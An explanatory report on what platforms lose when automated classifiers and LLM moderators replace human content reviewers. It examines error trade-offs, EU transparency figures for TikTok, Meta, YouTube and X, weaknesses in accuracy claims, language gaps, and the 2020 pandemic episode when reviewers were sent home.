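# Keeping meaningful human review when automated classifiers replace moderation teams

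## What did human reviewers do in a moderation system?

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's rules and acting on whatever breaks them. The service may delete the post, reduce its distribution, warn the user or suspend the account. In early internet forums, people read the exchanges themselves. Large platforms became too big for this long ago and built systems in which software handles most items and people handle the rest. These people, called reviewers, look at content to decide on it, label it or check it, and most of them work for outsourcing firms. The software is mainly classifiers, which score how likely an item is to break a rule. More recently, platforms have added LLM moderators, large language models that read an item together with the written policy and make the decision a reviewer used to make.

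As automated classifiers take over more of the work, platforms shrink their review teams. What a platform loses depends on what its reviewers did, and they did much more than remove bad posts.

### One post, from upload to quality check

When a user uploads a photograph, software first compares it with material the platform has already removed. Matching works very well for copies and near-copies, but poorly where a small change alters the meaning. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates this with a misleading health headline. A screenshot of the headline with a menu bar along the top still makes the same false claim, while a version with two words changed is accurate. Software struggles with this difference, which people see at once.

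The photograph matches nothing, so classifiers score it, and one of them returns 0.7 for hate speech. A separate enforcement system turns that score into an action. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual rule, which has two thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Sending a post to a reviewer is called escalation, or "deferral" in the technical literature.

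At 0.7, the post falls in the middle, and software routes it to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. According to Meta, its place in their queue depends on how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. The word in the caption may be abuse, or a member of the insulted group may be using it with pride. Meta's *How review teams work* uses this kind of case to explain why reviewers sometimes get background information along with a post. A reviewer who is still unsure can pass it to a specialist. For most decisions, though, reviewers have roughly 10 to 30 seconds, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025).

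The reviewer removes the post and marks the policy it broke. The platform notifies the user, who can appeal and get a new decision. The platform may later include the post in a sample it uses to check its own accuracy. A person then labels the post again. Sometimes a second person labels it too, and a third settles any disagreement.

### Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

Such a system can make two kinds of error. A wrongful action, or false positive, penalises an item or account that broke no rule. A miss, or false negative, leaves a violation in place. Precision is the share of items the system acted on that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system acted on. Prevalence is the share of all items, or of all views, that rule-breaking items account for, so it describes the platform rather than the system.

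The threshold decides how the errors fall. Take 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break a rule (the numbers are invented for easy arithmetic).

| | Remove above 0.9 | Remove above 0.6 | Remove above 0.9, reviewers decide between 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 600 | 1,500 | 930 |
| Wrongful actions | 30 | 600 | 30 |
| Misses | 430 | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 95% | 60% | 97% |
| Recall | 57% | 90% | 90% |
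| Posts that reviewers read | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 catches 330 more violations but causes 570 more wrongful removals. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes, but as long as it makes any, someone has to choose between more missed violations and more wrongful removals. Reviewers make that choice easier because, by reading fewer than 1 percent of the posts, they get the recall of the low threshold with the precision of the high one. This assumes they never err, which is optimistic when they have half a minute per post. The 100 violations that scored below 0.6 still stay up because no reviewer sees them.

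Lykouris and Weng find fixed thresholds wasteful. A type of post that looks clear on average but varies a lot from one post to the next can need human review more than a borderline type that varies little. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for review capacity, the number of items reviewers can judge properly in a given time. When too many posts arrive, the queue grows and harmful posts gather views while they wait.

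Labeling errors are a bigger problem when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to label samples. If true prevalence is θ, the model's recall is r and it wrongly marks a share f of harmless items, then measured prevalence is rθ + f(1 − θ). Suppose θ and f are both 0.1 percent and recall is perfect. Out of a million views, the model correctly marks 1,000 and wrongly marks 999, so about half of what it marks is harmless under the written policy, even though it wrongly marks only one in a thousand harmless items. Computing (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f) corrects the estimate, but this requires good values for r and f, which Pinterest gets by comparing the model's labels with people's.

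### The five jobs

The best-known job of human reviewers was deciding unclear cases. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says the company's technology is good at spotting repeated violations and obviously extreme content, while reviewers tend to make better decisions in ambiguous or complex cases. Meta wrote that in January 2022, before LLM moderators, and the gap between the two has probably narrowed since.

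Reviewers also decided appeals. A classifier that scores the same post twice will return much the same score, so an appeal corrects little unless it brings in a different judge or new information. A person can consider the user's explanation and notice when the rule fits the case badly. Human involvement in moderation is also partly a legal matter, and *Platforms on the hook* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) examines what EU law and human rights standards require.

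Reviewers also produce training data. When a Meta reviewer decides a case and marks the policy behind the decision, that record is used to train the classifiers, so no separate labelling is needed. However, reviewers only label the posts the system sends them, so the system learns little about the posts it was confident about. Lykouris and Weng call this problem selective sampling.

Measuring how often the system errs is a separate job that requires two different samples. To measure precision, a platform samples items it acted on and has people label them, as Meta's *Precision* describes. A high percentage can still hide many errors, since 10 million removals at 99 percent precision include 100,000 wrongful ones. Meta's *False Positive Volume* therefore describes a count of these errors. The company calculates it separately for each type of violation before adding up the results, because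 a very large and accurate spam operation would otherwise hide a poor record on threats.

A sample of removals doesn't include violations that the system missed, though. To find those, people have to do a random audit, which means reviewing a random sample of everything on the platform, including items no machine flagged. YouTube does a version of this by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Facebook (2019) compared its own sampling of views to air-quality testing and noted that the method finds harmful content that nobody had detected or reported. Because violations are rare, a plain random sample contains very few, so Pinterest samples risky and widely seen items more often and then gives each of them less weight in the estimate. People label less of these samples than they used to. At Pinterest, a language model now does most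 of the labeling and is checked against human majority votes, and Meta is also bringing AI into its prevalence measurement.

The last job, noticing new kinds of harm, is the hardest to document because it seldom has a queue or a metric. A classifier learns from past violations, but a reviewer who sees an unfamiliar scam forty times in a week can alert a colleague even if no rule covers it. Meta lists "novel" content among the things people judge better than its technology. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes how the people who labelled content also helped write the rules, by testing draft policies against edge cases and reporting where the wording failed.

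Taking reviewers off unclear cases also affects other work, though a platform may not expect it to. Reviewers produce labels and notice new harms while reading posts all day, and both stop when the reading stops. Appeals and measurement have their own queues and could continue, but they need the same trained staff with the same languages. A platform that lets those people go must deliberately keep some of them or give these jobs to software as well. It can put off that decision because removals continue at full speed, and the figures that would reveal a decline depend on human labels that may no longer be coming in.

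### Classifiers and LLM moderators

To build an older classifier, policy staff write guidelines, reviewers label thousands of examples, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores reproduce the labels. The classifier never receives the policy text as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer the policy from what the labelled examples have in common. Changing the policy requires new labels and retraining, and Palla and colleagues add that relabelling the old examples is often impractical.

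An LLM moderator receives an instruction, the policy and the item together, so staff change a rule by editing the policy text. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes the procedure. Experts label a small set of examples, the model labels the same set without seeing their answers, and the experts study the disagreements and rewrite whatever was ambiguous in the policy. OpenAI said this cut a policy revision from months to hours. LLM moderators still need thresholds. The model in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) produces a probability along with its verdict and written rationale, and somebody has to decide what probability is enough to act on.

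The new method, in which a model reads the policy, has its own weaknesses. Formatting changes that a human reader would ignore, such as replacing paragraphs with bullet points, can alter the output, and *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small edits to a policy's wording can flip decisions on unchanged content. A badly worded prompt affects every post it is applied to, whereas one labeller's misreading in the older pipeline had little effect among thousands of other labels. OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform its policy-reading models, which were slower and more expensive to run. To manage the cost, it used small classifiers to select the items worth a closer look. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the accuracy comparison may be out of date.

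LLM moderators still need human labels, though far fewer of them, and each label matters more. Palla and colleagues point out that checking whether a prompt conveys the policy's intent often means comparing the model's decisions with human ones. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts.

Output monitoring, in which automated systems check what an AI system produces and pass some cases to people, has the same structure as platform moderation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag ChatGPT conversations, trained reviewers who read the flagged activity in context, closer investigation of the most serious cases, bans, and appeals. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes estimating how common particular harms are and searching for misuse that existing detection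 misses. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, mentions using human review for edge cases and to audit the automated systems. The parallel is imperfect, since a private conversation with a chatbot usually has no bystander to report it. But platforms have run this kind of system for longer and in public view, so they provide the largest existing record of what happens when human reviewers are removed.

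### Why automation appeals to more than cost-cutters

Speed and consistency are better reasons to replace reviewers than the obvious one, saving money. Speed affects safety. Two of the four reasons Facebook gave in 2019 for harmful content reaching users were delays, one before detection and one while the content waited for review. Software can act before anyone has seen a post. Reviewers also read the same policy differently and take time to absorb changes to it, so two people who post the same thing may get different treatment. An LLM moderator applies new wording everywhere at once, although it also repeats its mistakes across similar posts.

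The most serious argument concerns how the work affects reviewers. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 reviewers at one international company, using a standard questionnaire on psychological distress. About 24 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe range. Those who saw distressing material daily reported more distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering) than those who saw it less often. A survey at a single point in time cannot prove that the exposure was the cause, but the response rate was high and the pattern matches earlier findings. However, half of the reviewers who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

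Reviewers in Africa seem to fare worse. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, gave the same questionnaire to 134 current and former reviewers there, and 55 percent scored in the moderate-to-severe or severe range. Former reviewers reported more distress than current ones, which suggests lasting damage, though the worst affected may have been the first to leave. The team recruited through reviewers' own online groups, so people with grievances may be over-represented. In interviews, reviewers blamed poor pay, expired work permits and useless wellness programmes as well as the content. Platforms could fix many of these working conditions without automating anything. However, Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, caution that researchers still measure this harm too poorly to judge which workplace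 improvements help.

York and McSherry (2026), who criticize automated moderation in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital-rights group EFF, still call sparing reviewers from distressing material its main benefit. They also note that the people who train the models face a similar ordeal. Partial automation may also concentrate the harm. Meta says that better technology has let its reviewers spend more of their time on severe content, which is a sensible use of scarce judgment but makes the reviewers' work more distressing.

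## How much moderation is now automated, and how accurate is it?

The most detailed public figures come from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish a report at least every six months. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, these reports must include how much content the platform took down, how often its automated systems err and which languages its reviewers speak. Virkkunen (2025), replying about changes at TikTok in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, said that the law sets no minimum number of reviewers, and that it allows automated moderation but requires platforms to be transparent about it.

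### Staff and removals at TikTok

TikTok reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* gives 5,807 for that December. According to Social Media Today, there were 3,738 in the first half of 2026, 41 percent fewer than in October 2024 but 64 more than in the previous half-year. Most of the reduction therefore took place during 2025, and the decline has since paused.

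| TikTok's EU report of | Reviewers | Removed without human review | Published quality figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 6,354 | 80% (videos) | – |
| February 2025 | 5,807 | – | 99.1% "accuracy" |
| August 2025 | – | – | 99.2% "accuracy" |
| February 2026 | 3,674 | 93.8% | 97.6% confirmed correct |
| August 2026 | 3,738 | 94.1% | – |

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of reviewers in London. The company has also cut moderation jobs in Berlin, the Netherlands and Malaysia. It made further cuts in July 2026, too late to appear in the latest EU figures.

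A platform can keep its total number of reviewers steady while losing those who can read a particular language. Euronews (2024) found that TikTok's German-language reviewers had fallen from 837 to 597 within a year, while staff who review profiles and photos without needing a particular language had risen from 413 to 1,508. TikTok (2024) said its reviewers covered at least one official language of every EU country, but English alone meets that standard in Ireland and Malta.

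The automated share did increase, but the size of the rise from 80 to 94 percent is uncertain. TikTok removed about 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025 and about 112 million in the second half, partly because the later total includes comments for the first time, as Global Dating Insights noted. Comments are short and very numerous, and software can probably handle most of them without human review. Adding them would raise the automated share even if nothing had changed for videos.

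People can remove more items even as the automated share rises. TikTok (2025) counted about 18 million proactive removals in the second half of 2024. If people still made 20 percent of them, they removed 3.6 million items. In the first half of 2026, people made 5.9 percent of about 104 million removals, or 6.1 million. These totals aren't strictly comparable because of the comments, but they suggest that a much smaller workforce may be removing more items.

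Even 6.1 million removals come to only about 13 per reviewer per working day, which would take a few minutes at 10 to 30 seconds per decision. Reviewers must therefore spend most of their day on other work, such as checking posts that turn out to be harmless, deciding appeals and labelling samples. No published automation figure covers this work, so nobody outside TikTok can tell how much of it was lost along with the 2,600 reviewers.

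### Meta's plan

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms that supply Meta's reviewers. Meta said it would deploy each system only after it consistently performed better than the current method. It also said that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police, and would continue to train and evaluate the systems.

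The change seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" implied. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers, and that Meta wanted to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* both summarise the story, but only The Decoder dates the shift of the first half, placing it in 2025, before Meta announced its plan. According to the report, Meta expects to save billions of dollars. Meta denies that money is the motive and points to better quality.

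Meta's 50 percent and TikTok's 94 percent measure different things. TikTok's figure is the share of all enforcement actions that no person decided. Meta's is a share of the review queue, which holds the cases that older classifiers had left for people. Suppose, as an invented example, that classifiers already settled 90 percent of Meta's cases. Giving LLMs half of the rest would bring the automated total to 95 percent, and giving them nine-tenths would bring it to 99 percent. The last few points matter more than their size suggests because they are the cases that the classifiers found hard or that users complained about.

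### Found by a machine or decided by one

Platforms often publish the share of violations that software detected, which readers easily confuse with the share that software decided. In Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, automated systems first detected 42.4 million of the 42.9 million YouTube items for which a detection method exists, or almost 99 percent. Reviewers may then check a detected item to confirm the decision, but Google doesn't say how often they do, so the share of automated enforcement could be anywhere from very low to almost 99 percent. The count also excludes 9.7 million videos and posts removed because YouTube closed the whole channel.

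In mid-2025, YouTube still had the equivalent of over 8,600 full-time staff working in moderation worldwide. Its figures for reviewers by language should be read cautiously, because a person counts as a reviewer for a language after reviewing ten videos in it over six months, and the English total includes engineers and product managers.

TikTok's worldwide figures are open to the same confusion. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos, of which automation detected and took down 152.6 million, or 87 percent, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. For the second quarter of 2026, Elton gives more than 97 percent of 188 million. If the two percentages measure the same thing, the number of videos that people took down fell from 22.7 million a quarter to under 6 million within six months. That may have happened, but the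 later figure covers videos removed "using automated detection technologies", which could also describe videos that software found and a person then judged. The EU figure of 94.1 percent explicitly excludes human review, so it is the better measure of automated decisions. It also covers a different period and includes comments, advertisements and live streams as well as videos, so comparing it with the 97 percent figure can't establish whether Europe gets more human attention.

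X is the hardest to assess. An older EU report by X, covering April to September, listed 1,275 reviewers worldwide. Of these, 1,117 worked mainly in English, 69 in German and one in Italian. About a third of the staff had been in their role for less than a year. X said it acts automatically on some detections, depending on the model's past accuracy, and sends others to reviewers, but this description doesn't include the share handled automatically.

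### Two official records that disagree

European law requires platforms to report their moderation in two ways, so one record can be checked against the other. Platforms send a short notice, called a statement of reasons, to a public database for each moderation action, and publish totals in half-yearly reports. Since July 2025 the reports have had to follow a common template, and the first ones in this format appeared in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these new reports with all 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025.

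The number of actions a platform reports should roughly match the number of statements it files. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, the two totals do match at Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest. TikTok reported 259 million such actions but filed statements for only 169 million. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on user content and filed 170,000 statements, while Snapchat reported 19.8 million and filed 690,000. X reported 20.9 million and filed none, because it submits statements only about illegal content.

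The records of automation are also inconsistent. Each statement has separate fields for whether software detected the item and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. TikTok marked 91 percent of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, but it made practically all of them on the same day as the post, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausibly fast for human work. Pinterest indicated in 99 percent of its statements that a person found the item and the decision was partly automated, but the company's report gives a very high share of solely automated action.

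The meaning of "partly automated" might explain some of this discrepancy, so the researchers counted partly automated decisions in the database as fully automated and compared the proportions again. Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube still reported far more automation in their reports than in the database. The differences at TikTok, Facebook and Snapchat were relatively small.

Trujillo and colleagues studied the quality of the reporting and did not try to establish how the platforms moderate. They suspect that separate teams produce each platform's database entries and its report, and read the same legal terms differently. The mismatch is clearest at X, which got the lowest possible score for its database entries and one of the highest for its report. TikTok's automated enforcement share of somewhat over 90 percent is the best supported of the published figures because two separate records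 point to it, though TikTok wrote both. For the other platforms, the public record doesn't establish what share of decisions software makes alone.

### Why a system can miss half the violations and still be 99.95 percent accurate

The new template also includes accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone, so it is nearly useless when violations are rare.

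Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, a system with those figures removes 520 of the violations and misses 480. Those 520 are 96 percent of the roughly 542 posts it removes, so about 22 of the removed posts broke no rule. The system makes about 502 errors in total, for an accuracy of 99.95 percent. A system that never removed anything would make 1,000 errors and have an accuracy of 99.9 percent.

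Recall and precision are more informative, but only if the platforms measured them on similar material, and they evidently did not. One can check this from the published numbers. Let v be the share of violations among the items a platform tested, a its accuracy, p its precision and r its recall. Misses make up v(1 − r) of all items and wrongful actions make up v × r(1 − p)/p. Together they must equal the error share, 1 − a. It follows that

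v = (1 − a) / [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p].

The first three columns below are the platforms' own figures, collected by Trujillo and colleagues. The last column is the formula's result, assuming each platform measured all three figures on the same items.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violations among the tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
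| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | no value fits |

Facebook seems to have tested its systems on something like ordinary traffic, where violations are rare, while X seems to have used a collection in which three-quarters of the items broke a rule. X's recall of 0.99 is therefore no evidence that it catches a larger share of violations than Facebook does. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of items, because a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 would put accuracy at about 0.90 or higher, which is more than Snapchat reports. Its figures may be averages of separate national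 ones.

Precision also depends heavily on the mix of violating and harmless items. X's numbers imply that its systems wrongly flagged about 0.6 percent of the harmless items in the test. If they did the same on a platform where one post in a thousand breaks a rule, only about 14 percent of the posts they flagged would be violations. They almost certainly do better in practice, because the harmless items in such a test tend to be borderline ones that software had already picked out. Still, nobody can apply the 0.998 figure to live traffic without knowing how X chose the test items.

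Two of the recall figures look odd for other reasons. TikTok's 0.938 is exactly the share of its removals that it made automatically. This may be a coincidence, but if TikTok reported that share as recall, the two would be equal only if the company had found every violation on the platform. YouTube's 0.0015 would mean that automation caught 15 violations in 10,000, yet software first detects almost 99 percent of the items YouTube acts on. YouTube may have counted only removals that no reviewer confirmed.

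YouTube's estimate of prevalence, which is based on sampled views, is more useful for measuring missed violations. Google put it at 0.10 to 0.12 percent of views in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14 to 0.15 percent in the second. The rise could come from a change in what people posted as easily as from weaker enforcement.

The meaning of TikTok's quality figures has also changed. TikTok (2023) judged its automated moderation by the outcomes of user appeals, so a wrongful removal that nobody appealed didn't count as an error. It later published an accuracy of 99.1 percent for the second half of 2024 and, in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that, under the new template, 97.6 percent of automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". The reported error share tripled from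 0.8 to 2.4 percent just after TikTok had laid off a large part of its workforce, but a change in measurement is at least as likely an explanation as the layoffs, because the new figure is a precision and the old one was probably based on appeals.

Software made about 105 million of TikTok's removals in the EU in those six months, so an error rate of 2.4 percent means about 2.5 million were wrongful.

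### Do Meta's models make fewer mistakes than people?

Unlike these figures, Meta's tests since March 2026 compare software with the reviewers it replaces. Meta reports that its LLMs make 13 percent fewer errors than people and find 10 percent more violations. This is the right comparison to make because reviewers with half a minute per post make many mistakes, and a model that makes somewhat fewer is an improvement even if it is far from perfect.

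Some results Meta published in March are stronger than the averages. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta also describes an account takeover that software recognised from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each looks innocent to a reviewer who sees it alone. Software can combine such signals across millions of accounts, an advantage that hiring more people wouldn't remove.

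The two averages are harder to interpret because Heise online and The Decoder give them without a sample size, a baseline or a breakdown by language or type of content. The baseline matters a great deal. The table applies Meta's two percentages to a set of posts with 1,000 violations, first for reviewers who find 80 percent of them and then for reviewers who find half. In both cases, reviewers also make 100 wrongful removals, and "errors" is assumed to cover both misses and wrongful actions.

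| | Reviewers find 80% | Reviewers find 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' misses | 200 | 500 |
| Reviewers' wrongful actions | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewers' errors in total | 300 | 600 |
| Model's errors in total (13% fewer) | 261 | 522 |
| Model's misses (10% more violations found) | 120 | 450 |
| Model's wrongful actions | 141 | 72 |

Meta's two claims are consistent with a 41 percent rise in wrongful removals if reviewers were good at finding violations, and with a 28 percent fall if they were poor at it. So the claims don't show whether an ordinary user is now more or less likely to lose a harmless post. Employees told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless content and that Meta lacks adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism, which it could answer by publishing figures for the two kinds of error separately.

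A second problem is that moderation has no answer key, so a test has to treat somebody's judgment as the truth. If that judgment comes from another hurried reviewer, the test will understate how good the model is. Suppose reviewers err in 10 percent of yes-or-no decisions and the model in 5 percent, independently of each other. Measured against another reviewer's verdicts, the model appears to be wrong 14 percent of the time and the reviewers 18 percent. The model makes half as many mistakes as the reviewers but appears to make only 22 percent fewer. Meta's real advantage could be larger than 13 percent for this reason.

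The bias can also go the other way. According to heise online, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If reviewers habitually make the same mistake, such as treating a joke within a community as abuse, the model will have learned it. If the test relies on similar decisions, it will count that mistake as correct for both the reviewers and the model. The test then measures agreement with Meta's reviewers, which is useful to know but different from accuracy.

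The 13 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often reviewers disagree with each other. Meta already collects this information when several people label the same sampled post. If two trained reviewers differ on one post in twenty, a model that cuts errors by 13 percent has made solid progress on fairly clear cases. If they differ on one in four, much of the measured error is disagreement over what the policy means, which a better model can't resolve.

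### Averages and the people they hide

Accuracy can improve on average while getting much worse for some users. In a hypothetical case, reviewers err on 10 percent of posts in every language, while a model errs on 8 percent in the languages that supply 95 percent of posts and on 22 percent in the rest. The model's overall error rate is 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent lower than the reviewers', but speakers of the less common languages face more than twice as many mistakes as before. Meta has not reported such a pattern, but its results vary by category. If the 60 percent improvement on sexual solicitation and the 13 percent average improvement come from comparable tests, the improvement must be below 13 percent for some other kinds of content.

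The best language-by-language evidence comes from Google Maps. For the first half of 2025, Google had people check a random sample of user contributions in each language and counted how often the automated decision was right. Overall accuracy was 88 percent. It was 93 percent in English (confidence interval 87 to 96), 76 percent in Irish, and 72 percent in Maltese (64 to 79). The width of the intervals suggests samples of only about 100 to 150 items per language, but the gap between English and Maltese is too large to be chance.

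Google's random audit found accuracy well below the near-perfect figures that most platforms report. The numbers don't apply directly to social media, because restaurant reviews are different material from social media posts. Social media platforms could still use Google's method and be as willing to publish an embarrassing result.

The low accuracy in Maltese and Irish probably has more to do with how little text is available to train the systems than with a lack of human reviewers. Google listed no Maltese or Irish reviewers for Maps, compared with 3,540 for English. But it also listed none for Bulgarian or Estonian, where accuracy was 88 and 87 percent, and only two for Greek, where accuracy was slightly higher than in English. The lack of reviewers may also make the accuracy figures less reliable, because Google treats human judgment as the correct answer and says that its reviewers sometimes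 use translation tools. If no fluent speaker checked the Maltese sample, the true accuracy could be higher or lower than the reported 72 percent.

The same staffing figures support one of the better arguments for LLM moderators, which is that they could help users whose languages have few or no human reviewers. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. YouTube had no Maltese reviewers, three for Irish and six for Slovak. X had a single reviewer working mainly in Italian. For many users, the alternative to a mediocre model was a reviewer using a translation tool, or no reviewer at all. A model that is right 75 percent of the time in Maltese could be an improvement for those users, but the platform would need someone who reads Maltese to check its accuracy.

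The European template requires error figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which was meant to make these differences visible. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, which mixes several languages in a country like Belgium. Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

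The timing of accuracy checks also matters. X says that before launching an automated rule, it draws a statistically significant sample of what the rule would catch and has reviewers check every item. After launch, it mainly watches for unusual changes in volume or complaints. Google similarly reports that its model for app store reviews had a precision of at least 90 percent at launch. Checking before launch is sensible, but the results become less relevant each month as users change their slang and spammers change their methods. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* therefore asks companies for regular audits of actual performance. The Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, also wants independent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating.

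Meta has a particular reason to repeat its tests because it recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. Results from one model don't carry over to another, even with the same policy and prompt, so the 13 and 10 percent figures apply only to whichever model Meta was testing at the time.

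## What happened after platforms cut their reviewers?

Tests like Meta's compare software with reviewers on the same posts. When a platform loses many reviewers at once, outsiders can instead compare its records from before and after the loss. Social scientists call such an event a natural experiment, because nobody designed it but it changes one thing abruptly enough that the effects may be visible. Those effects are hard to isolate because other things usually change in the same months, as many did at Twitter and Meta.

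### YouTube and Facebook in the pandemic

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home to protect them from Covid-19. Because the timing had nothing to do with how well the software worked, this is the episode that gives the clearest evidence of what happens when platforms lose reviewers.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how the company enforced its rules with few reviewers left. Normally, software flags videos and reviewers check them, clearing millions each quarter that broke no rule. YouTube could have kept accuracy high by acting only on the videos reviewers had time to check, but more harmful videos would have stayed up. Instead, it let the software remove videos without human review and accepted more wrongful removals. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more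 than tripled.

Facebook's figures moved in different directions. The table covers the quarter before the change, the first full quarter after it and, where available, the next quarter.

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | – |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | – |
| YouTube: videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 | – |
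| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: action on child nudity and exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 | – |
| Facebook: action on child nudity and exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook: action on violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
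| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

*YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (Tubefilter, 2020) collected YouTube's totals, which show that removals rose by 87 percent, a little less than the doubling YouTube announced. The share of appealed decisions that YouTube overturned rose from 25 to 50 percent. Creators filed about 160,000 more appeals than in the previous quarter and won about 120,000 more. If the usual appeals continued at the same volume and success rate, about three-quarters of the additional ones succeeded.

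Other changes may explain part of the doubling in the reversal rate. YouTube stopped issuing strikes, which can cost creators their channels, for most videos that no person had reviewed, so creators had less reason to appeal doubtful cases. It also assigned extra staff to appeals, and people confined to their homes probably uploaded different videos. But these changes seem unlikely to have doubled the rate by themselves, and YouTube said it was removing more harmless videos. How many more is unknown, because creators appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals.

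The policy also had a benefit. Three in four videos removed that quarter had ten views or fewer, according to BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020). Removing a dangerous video that early prevents nearly all the harm.

The clearest change at Facebook and Instagram was a drop in enforcement. Instagram acted on 79 percent less self-harm content and about half as much content involving child nudity and exploitation. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, blamed the shortage of reviewers. Rosen (2020) wrote in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relies heavily on people to review both kinds of material and to improve the technology that finds identical and near-identical copies. The technology's reliance on reviewers may explain why the drop was so steep. Once a reviewer confirms that an image breaks the rules, software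 can remove every copy of it, so each missing review can leave many copies online.

Facebook's self-harm figures are weaker evidence than Instagram's. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) notes that the count had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019. Most of the decline to 911,000 had therefore happened by the end of March, when reviewers had been away for at most a few weeks. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also lists a later revision of these numbers.

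### Why the two companies erred in opposite directions

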